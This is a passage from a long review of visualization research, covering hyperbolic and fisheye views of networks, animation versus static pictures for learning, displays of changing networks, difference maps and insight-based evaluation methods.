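A screen is flat, so the program has to map the hyperbolic plane onto a disk. Lamping and colleagues chose the Poincaré model, which preserves angles but turns most straight lines into arcs. They also tried the Klein model, which keeps lines straight but pushes nodes closer to the rim. The table shows where nodes would appear on a disk 600 pixels wide if each node has three children and links are 1.1 units long.

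| Links from the focus | Pixels from the center, Poincaré | Pixels from the center, Klein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 293 |
| 3 | 279 | 299 |
| 4 | 293 | 300 |

With more children per node, the rim gets crowded sooner. The hierarchy of 10,000 papers has ten branches at every level, so its links would have to be about 2.3 units long. With the root in the center, the 100 subfields would then lie only six pixels from the rim.

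When the user clicks a node, the program slides the whole tree across the hyperbolic plane until that node reaches the center. The slide preserves the tree's distances and angles on the plane, so the program never has to repeat the layout. On the screen, nodes grow as they approach the center and shrink as they move away from it.

Sliding can also rotate the tree. If a user moves from one node to several others and back, the tree usually returns at a different angle, because moving it around a closed loop in hyperbolic space rotates it. Lamping and colleagues tried two corrections. One keeps the edges at the root pointing in their original directions, and the other always fans out the selected node's children in the same direction, for example to the right.

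Lamping and colleagues estimated that a hyperbolic browser could show 1,000 nodes in a window of 600 by 600 pixels, compared with about 100 in an ordinary tree browser, although only the 50 or so nearest the focus had room for text. Four people used both browsers to find particular web pages. All four preferred the hyperbolic one, but there was no significant difference in time or number of actions. With only four people, the test could have missed anything but a very large difference.

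The geometry is also designed for trees rather than for networks in general. A tree of 10,000 nodes has 9,999 edges, so turning the citation network into a tree would leave out 20,001 of its 30,000 citations. Lamping and colleagues also had to reduce the web to a tree for their test, and noted that the tree had little to do with what the pages were about.

### Repairing a telephone network

The best-known result in favor of fisheye views comes from Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues (1993), in *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks*. They asked 20 computer science students and faculty members to repair a simulated telephone network of 154 nodes and 39 clusters, arranged in four levels. Participants had to find a broken line and reroute the connection around it.

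Opening a cluster with full zoom made it fill the screen and hid its surroundings, whereas the fisheye enlarged the cluster in place and shrank everything around it. At the experiment's setting, a cluster that made up 20% of the combined width of the nodes at its level would grow to 60% of the available width.

People took an average of 102 seconds and opened about six clusters with the fisheye, compared with 161 seconds and 11 clusters with full zoom. They completed 16 of 20 repairs correctly with the fisheye and 12 of 20 with full zoom, but the difference was not significant. The two views were about equally good for finding the break, so the fisheye's advantage came from the rerouting. With full zoom, people lost track of where they were and which nodes they had already examined. A third of the correct fisheye repairs took close to the smallest possible number of steps, while none of the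 full-zoom repairs did.

This is good evidence that people reroute connections better when they can see the surroundings, but weaker evidence that distortion helps. Cockburn and colleagues, discussing a 1996 version of the study, point out that the fisheye let people keep several clusters open at once and full zoom didn't. The advantage may therefore have come from having several foci. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that they hadn't examined how people used multiple foci. Cockburn and colleagues add that smooth zooming might have worked better than jumping to a full screen.

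A later experiment by Shoemaker and Gutwin has the same weakness. People selected pairs of distant points fastest with a fisheye that had several lenses, but no other interface offered more than one magnified view or combined panning with zooming. Plumlee and Ware's experiment with extra windows showed that several undistorted views can help too.

Schaffer and colleagues thought that 154 nodes and 39 clusters were close to the limit of what they could usefully show at once, even with a fisheye. Two participants preferred full zoom because they found the fisheye cluttered.

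### Strong and weak scent

At CHI'97, a human-computer interaction conference, a team using the hyperbolic browser beat five teams using other browsers in a public contest. The win drew attention to the technique, but a contest result depends on the teams' skill as well as their software. According to Cockburn and colleagues, earlier laboratory studies had found no significant advantage.

Pirolli and colleagues then compared the hyperbolic browser with Windows Explorer, the standard Windows file browser, in a series of experiments. The results depended on information scent, which is the set of cues, such as labels, that indicate what lies further along a path. For someone looking for a paper on auctions, a branch labeled "economics" has a strong scent, while one labeled "group 7" has almost none.

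People did well with the hyperbolic browser when the labels gave strong clues about where to look, known as information scent, and poorly when the scent was weak. Eye-tracking suggested that a weak scent forced people to search the crowded nodes toward the rim, which the browser made harder. Fitting in ten times as many nodes therefore helps only if people can tell which ones to explore. Clustering algorithms don't produce good labels by themselves, so an automatic grouping of 10,000 papers could easily have a weak scent.

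Plaisant, Grosjean and Bederson used the contest's data to compare both browsers with their own SpaceTree, which uses animated zooming to keep users oriented. Windows Explorer did best when people had to return to branches they had already opened, because it could keep several open. SpaceTree did well on some questions about the tree's shape, such as which nodes lie above a given one.

### Stretching against zooming

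Nekrasovski and colleagues, who found that an overview saved no time, also tested a rubber-sheet view, in which users could stretch one part of a large tree and the rest shrank. The researchers expected this view to help, but people were significantly faster with ordinary panning and zooming. For a large network, this result probably deserves more weight than the telephone study, because the comparison interface let people both pan and zoom and did not limit them to one cluster at a time.

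Other comparisons in the review by Cockburn and colleagues had mixed results.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding the odd one among nine squares | Fisheye lens faster than zooming alone, slower than two interfaces with a separate detail view |
| Identifying and dragging file icons | Fisheye slowest and least liked |
| Searching scatterplots on a mobile device | No significant difference in time between fisheye and zooming; people preferred the fisheye |
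| Navigating on a small screen | Fisheye fastest |
| Monitoring a network on a small screen | Zooming fastest |
| Dragging the pointer along a narrow path | Three kinds of fisheye all faster than panning, zooming or an overview |

The last result is promising for networks, since a reader sometimes has to follow one long edge across a crowded drawing. But the path in such a task is already marked. Tracing a route between two papers also means choosing an edge at every node, and a fisheye doesn't make that choice easier if it has shrunk the next node. In the small-screen experiment, the zooming interface had only two levels, which may be why it did worse on the navigation task.

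Some of the benefit of focus-plus-context views may come from the context alone. Baudisch and Good's screen with a sharp center shows context without distortion, yet its advantage over zooming and overviews reached 56% in tasks with a map of London and a circuit diagram.

### Targets that move

If the focus follows the pointer, a fisheye makes nodes hard to click on. Suppose the screen is 1,000 pixels wide, d is 3 and the pointer is in the middle, at 500. A node whose undistorted position is 600 appears at 750. If the user moves the pointer to 750, the focus moves too, and the node shifts to 375. To reach the node, the user has to move the pointer to its undistorted position, 600, even though it first appeared at 750.

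Older versions of the Dock, the row of icons on Apple computers, had this problem because the icons grew and shifted as the pointer approached. Bederson's fisheye menus, which magnify the lines of a long menu near the pointer, are another example. Hornbæk and Hertzum found that people selected items more slowly from these than from ordinary nested menus and made little use of the shrunken part of the menu.

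Gutwin tested a remedy he called speed-coupled flattening, in which the distortion fades as the pointer speeds up and returns once it slows down. In the example, a user who moves quickly toward 750 would see the node slide back to 600 and could aim for it there. Gutwin found that the technique eased the problem.

Growth alone doesn't make targets harder to hit. In two other studies, people hit targets faster when each one expanded around its own fixed center, even if it started to grow only after the pointer had covered 90% of the distance. The hyperbolic browser avoids the problem by moving nothing until the user clicks. This seems the safest choice for a network, where a dense cluster may have dozens of small targets side by side.

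### Misjudged distances and false crossings

Distortion also makes equal distances look unequal. With d = 3, the four quarters of the distance from the focus to the edge take up 57%, 23%, 12% and 8% of the displayed distance, starting at the focus. Two clusters near the edge can seem to merge, and a single cluster at the focus can seem to break up.

Directions change as well. If the focus is in the middle of a square drawing and a node lies a quarter of the way from there to the right edge and three-quarters of the way to the top, the node's direction from the focus changes from 72 degrees above the horizontal to 58. Sarkar and Brown's second version preserves directions, but only those measured from the focus.

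Zanella, Carpendale and Rounding tested ways of making the distortion easier to interpret. Cockburn and colleagues report that simple grid lines worked best and shading was less effective. A grid shows the reader where the surface has stretched, as lines of latitude and longitude do on a world map, but it also adds lines to a network drawing that may already have too many.

These errors probably matter less in a force-directed drawing, because directions have no fixed meaning and stretching the drawing doesn't change which nodes are connected. People may have liked the fisheye for scatterplots for a similar reason, since the researchers suggested that the tasks in that experiment didn't require judging relative positions.

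Distortion can also make edges cross that don't cross in the original, which matters a great deal in a network. This can happen in Sarkar and Brown's fisheye because, to save time, they moved only the two ends of each straight edge and drew a new straight line between them. They noticed it on a map of the United States, where two of Idaho's borders crossed. Moving many points along each edge would prevent it, but would produce curved lines and require more computation. In 1992, they considered this too slow for dragging the focus in real time. Today's computers could do it for far more edges, but readers would still have to follow curves that change shape whenever the focus moves.

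### Finding a place again

A fisheye disrupts a reader's mental map because everything moves when the focus moves. In *Finding Things in Fisheyes* (Skopik and Gutwin, 2003), 17 computer science students looked at a network of web page thumbnails, distorted with Sarkar and Brown's formula, and explained how they would remember particular nodes. Most relied on color until the distortion reached d = 5, when nodes away from the focus became too small for their colors to show. They then relied more on the shapes formed by nodes and edges. Some used screen position, but only to find the right neighborhood.

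In a second study, seven of these students saw a node outlined in red and tried to find it again after the program moved the focus and removed the outline. They did this five times at each of four levels of distortion, for 140 attempts. More distortion tended to make them slower and less accurate, but it accounted for only 18% of the variation in time and about 4% of the variation in accuracy. How far the focus moved had no significant effect. The number of steps between the node and the nearest landmark, such as a node with an unusual color, accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy.

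Landmarks may therefore matter more than the amount of distortion. The experiment was too small to settle this, and with only five nodes per level, one level could have had easier nodes than another. Still, designers can easily apply the finding, for instance by giving a few well-known papers a distinctive color that stays visible when their nodes shrink.

The same two researchers later worked on marking the places a user has already visited. Users can then look for a visible mark instead of relying only on memory. The marks should help most when there are only a few, because an analyst who has opened 200 papers will have to search through 200 marks.

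A more direct solution is to keep everything in place. In an experiment with long documents, people used an interface that switched between one page at reading size and small pictures of all the pages in fixed positions. They found pages faster than with other interfaces that used panning, zooming or overviews, especially pages they had seen before. A citation browser could likewise switch between a fixed drawing of the whole network and a readable view of one part. Users would no longer see both at once, but each field would always be in the same place in the drawing.

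### Several foci in virtual reality

Virtual reality can provide something like a fisheye view without distorting the network. To a user standing inside a three-dimensional drawing, nearby nodes look large and distant ones small. In their survey, Joos and colleagues describe an experiment by Sorger and colleagues in which this inside view made local searches more efficient without disorienting people. But in a study by Kotlarek and colleagues, virtual reality helped people interpret a network's structure, while a flat screen was better for remembering where things were.

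Distant nodes are still hard to reach and may lie behind others. *Multi-Focus Probes for Context-Preserving Network Exploration and Interaction in Immersive Analytics* (Zimmermann and Bruckner, 2025) describes a system in which the user places transparent balls, called probes, around the parts of interest. A copy of each part appears in front of the user, who can turn it, edit it and connect its nodes to those in other copies. Colored cones point toward the probes, and a tunnel links each probe to its copy.

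Users can also deform the network by pulling on several probes at once. Nodes inside a probe move with it. Every other node moves in a weighted average of the probes' directions, with nearer probes weighted more heavily. A node one meter from one probe and three meters from another gets 75% of its movement from the first and 25% from the second. This can pull a dense tangle apart, but it also changes positions that the user may have learned.

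Zimmermann and Bruckner demonstrated the system on a network of 95 soccer players and 1,046 links, and left user testing to future work. A test could help answer the question the telephone experiment left open, because the system can show several copies without deforming the network. If one group used only the copies and another could also stretch the network, with the same number of probes, any difference between the groups would come from the distortion, not the number of foci.

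## Whether motion and control improve learning and comparison

In a fisheye view, nodes move because the reader has changed the focus, and the movement means nothing. An animation can use movement to show something, such as how a machine turns or how a network grows. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed the experiments and found little support for many designers' expectation that this would help people learn.

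They explained the disappointment with two principles. The first, congruence, is that a picture's structure and content should match those of the idea the reader is meant to form. People think of a route as a series of turns, for example, so a good route map emphasizes turns. Animation should therefore suit anything that changes over time. The second principle, apprehension, is that readers must be able to perceive and understand the picture accurately, and many animations are too fast or complex for that. Painters got the legs of galloping horses wrong for generations because the legs moved too quickly to see. People also tend to think of a continuous process as a series of steps, which a row of still pictures shows directly. Readers can look back at any of those pictures, which they can't do with an animation as it plays.

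Their main criticism was that the animations that had outperformed static pictures usually contained more information. In one experiment, students learned about speed and distance either from moving dashed lines or from a table of numbers. In another, only the animated diagram of the heart included the pathways of the blood. In a third, a continuous animation of the Pythagorean theorem outperformed a paper diagram that left out the small movements between the main steps. Other experiments let only the animation group control the display or predict what would happen next, either of which can help people learn without any animation.

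Two of the failures they describe involved tasks similar to reading a network. Morrison and Tversky taught people which paths were allowed among a set of people or objects, and animating the paths gave no benefit over static diagrams. Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko taught college students algorithms such as depth-first search, which visits the nodes of a network one by one. Watching an animation helped about as much as looking at static pictures and predicting the result.

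Tversky and colleagues set a strict standard for concluding that motion itself helps. An animation doesn't meet it just by easily showing small movements that would take 20 pictures to print. That is a real advantage, and they agree that it would be reason enough to use an animation.

### A small average advantage

Later researchers combined the experiments in meta-analyses, which put results from different tests on a common scale. The usual measure is

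g = (average score with animation − average score with static pictures) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores vary. Some researchers use a closely related measure called d.

*Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) combined 26 studies. It partly answered the earlier criticism by including only studies in which both versions had roughly the same content and the animation had little or no interactivity. *Does animation enhance learning?* (Berney and Betrancourt, 2016) later covered 61 experiments with 7,036 people.

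| | Höffler and Leutner | Berney and Betrancourt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 76 | 140 |
| Animation significantly better | 21 | 43 |
| Static pictures significantly better | 2 | 14 |
| No significant difference | 53 | 83 |
| Average effect | d = 0.37 | g = 0.226 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.25 to 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.33 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with an animation would do better than about 64% of learners with static pictures according to the earlier analysis, and 59% according to the later one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

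The experiments behind this average differ widely in their results. For networks, the most relevant difference is between iconic pictures, which look like what they show, and abstract ones, such as diagrams, charts and maps. A node-link diagram of citations is abstract in this sense. Berney and Betrancourt found an average effect of 0.245 in 91 comparisons with iconic pictures and 0.006 in 26 comparisons with abstract ones.

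The confidence interval for abstract pictures runs from −0.18 to 0.19, so animation could still help or harm a little. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Berney and Betrancourt treated several test scores from the same experiment as independent results. They acknowledge that this overstates the estimates' precision.

### Why the pacing result doesn't test control

Berney and Betrancourt also sorted the comparisons by how much control learners had over the pace.

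| Control over the pace | Comparisons | Average effect of animation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.309 |
| Play button | 17 | 0.129 |
| Play and stop buttons | 15 | 0.061 |
| Also rewinding, fast-forwarding and repeating | 12 | −0.120 |

Only the effect in the top row is significantly different from zero. The table doesn't show that control makes animations worse, because every effect in it comes from comparing an animation with static pictures, not from comparing the same animation with and without control.

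Suppose people in one experiment score 50 with static pictures and 55 with a self-playing animation. In a second experiment, on a different subject, people score 70 with static pictures and 69 with an animation they can pause and rewind. Animation's advantage falls from five points to minus one. But people in the second experiment might have scored only 60 with the animation if they couldn't pause and rewind it, in which case being able to do so added nine points.

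The experiments differed in other ways. At least three of the 12 comparisons with full control used abstract pictures, for which animation had almost no average advantage anyway.

A proper test gives two groups the same animation and lets only one of them control it. Berney and Betrancourt cite several studies in which controlling the pace helped and several in which it didn't. Federico and Miksch (2016), in *Evaluation of two interaction techniques for visualization of dynamic graphs*, describe an experiment by Rey and Diehl in which controlling an animation's speed brought no significant benefit. Rey and Diehl also found that permanently visible labels worked better than tooltip labels, which supports Archie Tse's advice not to rely on tooltips.

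### Learning how something moves

Animation has a clearer advantage when people need to learn the movement itself. *When learning from animations is more successful than learning from static pictures* (Ploetzner, Berney and Bétrancourt, 2021) describes a re-analysis of the 2016 data that sorted the comparisons by what people had to learn. The average effect was 0.043 when the details of the change didn't matter. It was 0.340 when people had to learn something simple about the change, such as the direction of a movement, and 0.647 for something harder, such as whether an object sped up.

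They then tested this on 88 university students with a machine made of linked moving parts, which turns a steady rotation into an uneven one with three pauses. Students spent two minutes looking at one picture of the machine, four pictures, or an animation they couldn't control. They then had to pick the correct motion of each part from four short animations. After another look, they had to pick the correct arrangement of each pair of connected parts from four pictures. Half the students did the two tests in the opposite order. Guessing would give 25% on either test.

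| What students saw | Motions correct | Arrangements correct |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 35% | 98% |
| Four pictures | 33% | 73% |
| Animation | 76% | 73% |

The motion test was easier for the animation group, who had already seen the correct movements, while the other students had to work them out. Tversky and colleagues criticized a similar problem. Ploetzner and colleagues could reply that showing motion is what animation is for, and they say they tested perception rather than whether students understood how the machine worked.

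The arrangement test matters more for networks, because most questions about a network concern how its parts connect. People who saw the animation remembered how the parts fitted together less well than people who saw one picture. People who saw four still pictures did just as poorly, so motion may not be the cause. The animation and the four pictures may both have given people too much to look at.

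### Animating a network that changes

These results give little reason to animate a network that stays the same, since it has no movement to learn. But many networks change. The citation network gains papers every year, and money moves between different bank accounts from month to month. Researchers usually divide a changing network into timeslices, each showing the nodes and edges of one period.

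An animation shows one timeslice at a time. New nodes and edges fade in, removed ones fade out, and the remaining nodes slide to their new positions. The usual alternative is small multiples, which puts the timeslices side by side. Six timeslices in a grid on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen get 640 by 540 pixels each. An animation can give each one the whole screen, but the reader has to remember the earlier ones.

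*Animation, Small Multiples, and the Effect of Mental Map Preservation in Dynamic Graphs* (Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud, 2011) compared animation with small multiples on five kinds of question about how a network changed. People were faster with small multiples on all five, but made more errors with them on the two that asked which nodes or which edges had appeared in the same timeslice.

Haste doesn't seem to explain these errors, because slower answers tended to be less accurate. Perhaps it is easier to notice things that fade in together than to find them by comparing two small pictures. The researchers recommend animation for these two tasks if accuracy matters more than speed. In a study with social network data, Farrugia and Quigley also found that people answered faster with small multiples, but they found no significant difference in errors.

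### Keeping nodes in place

The 2011 experiment also tested whether it helps readers to keep nodes in similar positions from one timeslice to the next, which is called preserving the mental map or drawing stability. Laying out each timeslice separately can make each one as readable as possible, but the same node may then jump across the screen between timeslices.

Federico and Miksch describe three ways to prevent this. A program can merge all the timeslices, lay out the merged network once and use those positions in every timeslice, so that nothing moves. It can pull each node toward a reference position while letting it move a little. Or it can connect each node by a spring to its own copies in the neighboring timeslices. All three methods keep positions more stable but make the layout of some timeslices less readable.

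Stability made little difference in the 2011 experiment, and results from other studies conflict. Purchase and colleagues found that it helped with several tasks, but Saffrey and Purchase found that it could make drawings harder to read, especially when it caused nodes to overlap.

Color probably explains part of the disagreement. In the 2011 experiment, the nodes that people were asked about usually kept a distinctive color, so people could find them even after they moved. In *Mental Map Preservation Helps User Orientation in Dynamic Graphs*, Archambault and Purchase colored the nodes only in the first timeslice. Stability then had a strong effect on how well people could find particular nodes again and follow long paths. The study found no significant difference between animation and small multiples.

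*Can Animation Support the Visualization of Dynamic Graphs?* (Archambault and Purchase, 2016) reanalyzes the same data for the unstable drawings only. The 28 participants had seen six timeslices of an online discussion, with 46 to 85 nodes each. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one, on the screen and in steps through the network, not just whether it was right or wrong.

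With animation, people's answers were closer to the correct node when they had to follow one or three nodes, but not when they had to follow five. They also traced paths of three, five and seven nodes more accurately, and were slightly faster overall. Earlier vision experiments had found that people can follow up to five identical moving objects at once, but less reliably as the number rises. Connected nodes tend to move together, which may be why people could follow longer paths.

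This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because the researchers chose the new measures after the original analysis had found no difference. They also don't recommend animation in general, and expect small multiples to be better if the layout can be stable or if color can mark the important nodes. On this evidence, animation mainly helps when nodes have to move.

### Coloring what has changed

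With either display, readers still have to find the changes themselves. A difference map finds them automatically. If E₁ is the set of edges in one timeslice and E₂ is the set in the next, the program sorts the edges into three groups and gives each a color:

- added: edges in E₂ but not in E₁
- removed: edges in E₁ but not in E₂
- kept: edges in both.

*Difference Map Readability for Dynamic Graphs* (Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud, 2011) tested difference maps, which use color to show which nodes and edges were added or removed between one point in time and the next. People viewed networks with and without the maps, using animation, a slide show without smooth transitions, and small multiples. They made significantly fewer errors with the maps when judging how many edges the network had gained or lost, and they preferred the maps for every kind of question.

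The benefit makes sense because the program does the comparison and readers only have to look at the result. The main drawback is that color can no longer show other information, such as the field a paper belongs to. A map of changes between neighboring timeslices also makes slow trends hard to see. If a field loses two citation links every month, each map shows a trivial change, although the field loses 24 links in a year.

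### Choosing which moments to compare

Small multiples work less well when there are too many timeslices to fit on the screen. Lee, Archambault and Nacenta (2020) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Interactive Visualization Techniques for Time Navigation of Dynamic Graphs*, using a network of 776 Instagram users and 8,182 interactions over 30 days. They divided the network into 120 six-hour timeslices and kept every node in a fixed position.

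The 24 participants used three interfaces on a large touchscreen. The first was an animation with a slider. The second was a row of small multiples that showed four at a time, and people scrolled to see the rest. In the third, people dragged a finger along a timeline to choose periods, and up to four appeared side by side.

The table gives average times relative to the fastest interface for each task. Where two interfaces both have a 1, the difference between them was not significant. "Near" means the timeslices were 18 hours apart or the period lasted 18 hours, and "far" means four days in either case.

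| Task | Distance in time | Animation | Small multiples | Chosen periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find edges that disappear between separate timeslices | Near | 1.61 | 1.42 | 1 |
| | Far | 1.91 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Find when a cluster is densest | Near | 1.24 | 1 | 1 |
| | Far | 1.34 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Find when a marked node is smallest | Near | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1 |
| | Far | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing periods helped most when people had to compare many edges at two distant moments. They answered each question about a minute faster than when scrolling through small multiples, and were five percentage points more accurate. This fits Plumlee and Ware's model of visual memory, because small multiples made people remember a set of edges while they scrolled past more than a dozen other pictures. The advantage disappeared when they only had to remember the size of one node.

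Selecting periods was a nuisance when participants had to inspect every timeslice in a long period, because they had to place and move each selection by hand and often resized one by accident. For this task, 92% of participants preferred small multiples, but 88% preferred selecting periods when they compared edges.

Lee and colleagues had themselves designed the interface for choosing periods, all the participants came from their own department, and they used only one network. But the interface wasn't better on every task, which makes the result more believable.

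Control helped here because it let people place two still pictures side by side. An author who knows which two moments to show could do the same in print. Lee and colleagues also say that animation might work better when a presenter explains it and points out where to look. Their participants had to find the changes on their own, so that question remains open.

### The same network with and without controls

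Federico and Miksch showed people the same networks with and without interactive controls, a comparison missing from most experiments. They analyzed data from 63 students. The networks represented friendships among 38 or 49 university freshmen and were shown as three timeslices side by side.

One control highlighted a node and its neighbors in all three timeslices when a student pointed at that node. The other was a slider that changed the layout's stability, from fixed node positions to a freer layout for each timeslice. Students worked with each control alone, with both, and with neither.

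| Question | Effect of highlighting | Effect of the stability slider |
|---|---|---|
| When does a node appear? | Fewer errors | No significant effect |
| When does an edge appear? | Fewer errors, faster | Fewer errors |
| When does a node have the fewest edges? | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, slower |
| When is the shortest path between two nodes longest? | Fewer errors, slower | Fewer errors, slower |
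| Is the number of separate pieces changing? | Fewer errors, slower | Fewer errors |
| Is the total number of edges changing? | No significant effect | Fewer errors |

For the question about shortest paths, students with both controls were no slower than students with neither. Federico and Miksch suspect that these students loosened the layout to guess which nodes were close, then fixed it again to find the same nodes in each timeslice. To estimate the total number of edges, students may have loosened the layout and judged by the area the drawing covered. If so, an unstable layout can also carry useful information.

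This is good evidence that simple controls can reduce errors in reading a network. But an author who knows that readers will ask about node 27 can color it in a printed figure and probably get much of the same benefit. Interactive highlighting is more useful when the author can't predict the question, because covering every node in print would take 49 versions of the larger network, or 10,000 versions of a network of 10,000 papers. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would be as large in a network of that size, where pointing at one paper might highlight hundreds of neighbors.

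### Transitions between views

The doubts about animation apply mainly to displays in which readers have to learn something from the movement. An animated transition is meant only to show where each node goes when a reader opens a group or changes the layout. The nodes slide to their new places, and the picture is still again within a second.

*Animated Transitions in Statistical Data Graphics* (Heer and Robertson, 2007) found in two experiments that animating transitions between common charts, such as bar charts, pie charts and scatterplots, could significantly improve people's perception of the graphics. Archambault and Purchase list similar results for networks. For example, smooth transitions reduced errors when people looked for routes on metro maps, and helped people who were panning and zooming around a network too large for the screen.

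Nearly all of the network experiments compared a smooth change with a sudden jump. They show that if the view has to change, it should usually change smoothly, but not that a changing view is better than two views side by side.

Tversky and colleagues also made an exception for this use of animation, which they thought was the most promising one. They argued partly that such transitions had lasted for years in many interfaces, but admitted this was weak evidence because bad features can last too. The later experiments are stronger evidence for the exception.

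### One network under two conditions

The same findings apply when the two versions of a network differ in something other than time, such as weekday and weekend payments. Suppose a fraud analyst has 200 payment links from March and 200 from April, and 150 links appear in both months. The combined network has 250 links, of which 150 stayed, 50 disappeared and 50 are new.

The analyst should probably lay out the combined network once and use the same positions for both months. If the two drawings are side by side, pointing at an account in one should highlight it in the other. If a payment link is about as hard to remember as one of Plumlee and Ware's shapes, a reader can check three links at a time and needs 67 trips between the drawings to check all 200 from March. By their estimates, this takes about a minute with both drawings open and almost seven minutes by zooming back and forth. A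 difference map with the 150 unchanged links in pale gray would show the 100 changed links immediately.

Animation may still be useful when there are only two versions. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraiya and colleagues in which animation worked better for tasks about two points in time, while displays that showed all the timeslices worked better for tasks about more than two. Archambault and Purchase describe work by Zaman and colleagues, who found that animated transitions could help people notice which nodes and edges had appeared in a directed network, especially when color marked the differences. A button that switches between March and April in the same space would therefore be a sensible addition to a difference map.

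Difference maps can also mislead when edges have weights. Suppose 40 accounts each paid B $5,000 in March and $4,000 in April. A map that records only whether a payment exists shows no change, and neither does one that colors only changes of at least $2,000, even though B received $40,000 less in April. Merging the 40 accounts before comparing the months would reveal the drop, for the same reason that merging helped with filtering.

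The program also needs a rule for deciding which nodes are the same in both networks. This is easy for bank accounts but harder for parts of a language model. In Franco and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits, the same attention head relies on different information in each sentence. A difference map would mark that head as unchanged, and readers would have to examine the edges leading to it and their descriptions to learn that the information had changed.

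## Whether exploring yields insight or wandering

Most experiments on network displays give people a question with a known answer, such as which edges disappeared between two moments, and measure how quickly and accurately they answer it. This method suits analysts who already have a question. But people often explore a network because they don't have one yet, and measuring their answers to a question they were given can't show whether the display would have led them to ask it.

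Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, argued that researchers have to keep such tasks overly simple to score them, so the tasks are a poor model of real analysis. A fraud analyst might quickly find the path between two accounts when told to look for it, but never look for it otherwise. Quadri, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You See What I See?*, similarly distinguish what people can read from a chart from what they will notice in it. They asked people to describe line graphs, bar graphs and scatterplots modeled on ones in the popular media, without telling them what to look for. For 59% of the graphs, the patterns people described didn't fully match what the designers had wanted to convey.

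### Counting insights

Saraiya and colleagues proposed counting insights, which they defined as individual observations about the data. Participants explore freely while thinking aloud, and researchers pick out each distinct observation from the video. The researchers also note when it came and whether it answered a question the participant had listed at the start or was unexpected.

A biologist who knows the data then rates the value of each insight from 1 to 5. A simple fact, such as one gene being very active in one experiment, gets 1 or 2. An observation about a particular biological process gets 3, and one that confirms, contradicts or suggests a hypothesis gets 4 or 5. The biologist also judges whether the insight is broad, like a general trend, or deep, like a detailed link between two genes. The biologist and a visualization expert decide together whether the person misread the display.

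They tried the method on 30 people with degrees in biology. Each person analyzed one of three datasets, which had 170 to 1,060 genes each, using one of five programs for analyzing gene activity. Two people worked on each combination of program and dataset. After a 15-minute lesson, people worked until they thought they would learn nothing more.

Spotfire, a program with sliders that filter several linked charts at once, led to the most insights and the highest total value. GeneSpring had the widest choice of displays but led to significantly less value than Spotfire, and two of its six users gave up after trying to learn it for 45 minutes. Users reached their first insights fastest with Clusterview, a simple program that shows the data as a grid of colored cells.

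Some programs worked well only on certain data. HCE, which automatically places similar rows and columns next to each other, did best on a dataset about three viruses. It did poorly on the other two datasets, where the original column order was meaningful. Users could have turned the reordering off, but the four who would have gained most didn't know they could and didn't ask. People viewing a network may be just as unlikely to question a layout they could change.

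People weren't always good judges of how much they had learned. With lupus data, Clusterview and Spotfire users gained about as much insight, but Spotfire users thought they had learned much more. Spotfire and GeneSpring users' estimates of how much they had learned kept rising after they stopped making new observations. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that looking at the same data in several ways reassured people that they hadn't missed much.

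With only two people per combination, one talkative or unusually motivated person could change the result. The novices also needed more prompting to say what they saw, so a count of insights partly measures how willing people are to speak. Most sessions lasted under two hours and nobody was analyzing their own data, which may be why nearly all the insights were broad.

The rating scale is also flawed, because five trivial facts can score as much as one new hypothesis. An expert who already knows the results may recognize a rediscovery more readily than a new finding. A count of insights also leaves out any important pattern that every participant missed. Because all five programs were interactive, the experiment can't show whether people would have learned less from static figures.

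### Tasks and insights compared

North and colleagues later evaluated the same displays using both insights and timed tasks. Gomez, Guo and colleagues (2014) report in *An Insight- and Task-based Methodology for Evaluating Spatiotemporal Visual Analytics* that the insight results supported some of the task results and contradicted others. He, Micallef and colleagues (2020) note in *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* that most of those displays were static. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the value of interaction, though it is a good reason to use both methods.

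Gomez and colleagues combined the two methods in one experiment on networks. They showed 24 participants four node-link layouts of short messages and their authors, from a fictional city with an epidemic. One layout was force-directed, and the others positioned messages by place, by time or by both. Half the participants saw a network of 149 nodes, and the other half saw one of 1,073. With each layout, participants answered four lookup questions and then explored for at least three minutes, writing down anything relevant to the outbreak. Each new claim earned two points, plus one for every new message that supported it.

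The layout had no significant overall effect on speed, accuracy or insight scores. But people rated the force-directed layout much less helpful for understanding the data. It averaged 3.3 out of 7 for the small network and 1.6 for the large one, while no other layout averaged less than 4.5. Yet it was, if anything, faster for some questions. For example, finding out when a message in the large network had appeared took about 49 seconds with it and 75 to 101 seconds with the others.

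Insight scores depended more on the order in which people used the layouts. People scored higher with the first layout than with the third or fourth. All four showed the same data, and a claim earned points only the first time a person made it. This is a general difficulty with measuring insight, because someone who has explored a dataset can't discover the same things again with a second display.

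### Interactive charts against static ones

In *Charting EDA*, Wootton, Fox and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by giving each of their 13 participants two different datasets. The participants regularly explored data at work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, charts and text. They spent about 25 minutes on one dataset with static charts, then about as long on the other with interactive features as well, such as selecting points in one chart to highlight the same cases in others. They could also ignore the charts and write code.

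People commented on relationships between variables earlier with interactive charts than with static ones. The middle half of these comments came between 28% and 75% of the way through the session with interactive charts, and between 43% and 85% with static charts. The comments made with interactive charts also tended to involve more variables at once. One participant wondered whether the program would let her select two groups together, which gave her the idea to look at countries with both high incomes and long lives. She said the idea "would not have occurred to me" without an interactive chart.

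The static session always came first, because the interactive features built on the static charts. By the second session, everyone had more practice with the software, which might explain part of the difference. Wootton and colleagues also didn't check whether the observations were correct. Some analysts didn't examine each variable by itself, a step that can reveal errors in the data. Combining more variables also creates more opportunities for coincidental patterns, since ten variables form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three.

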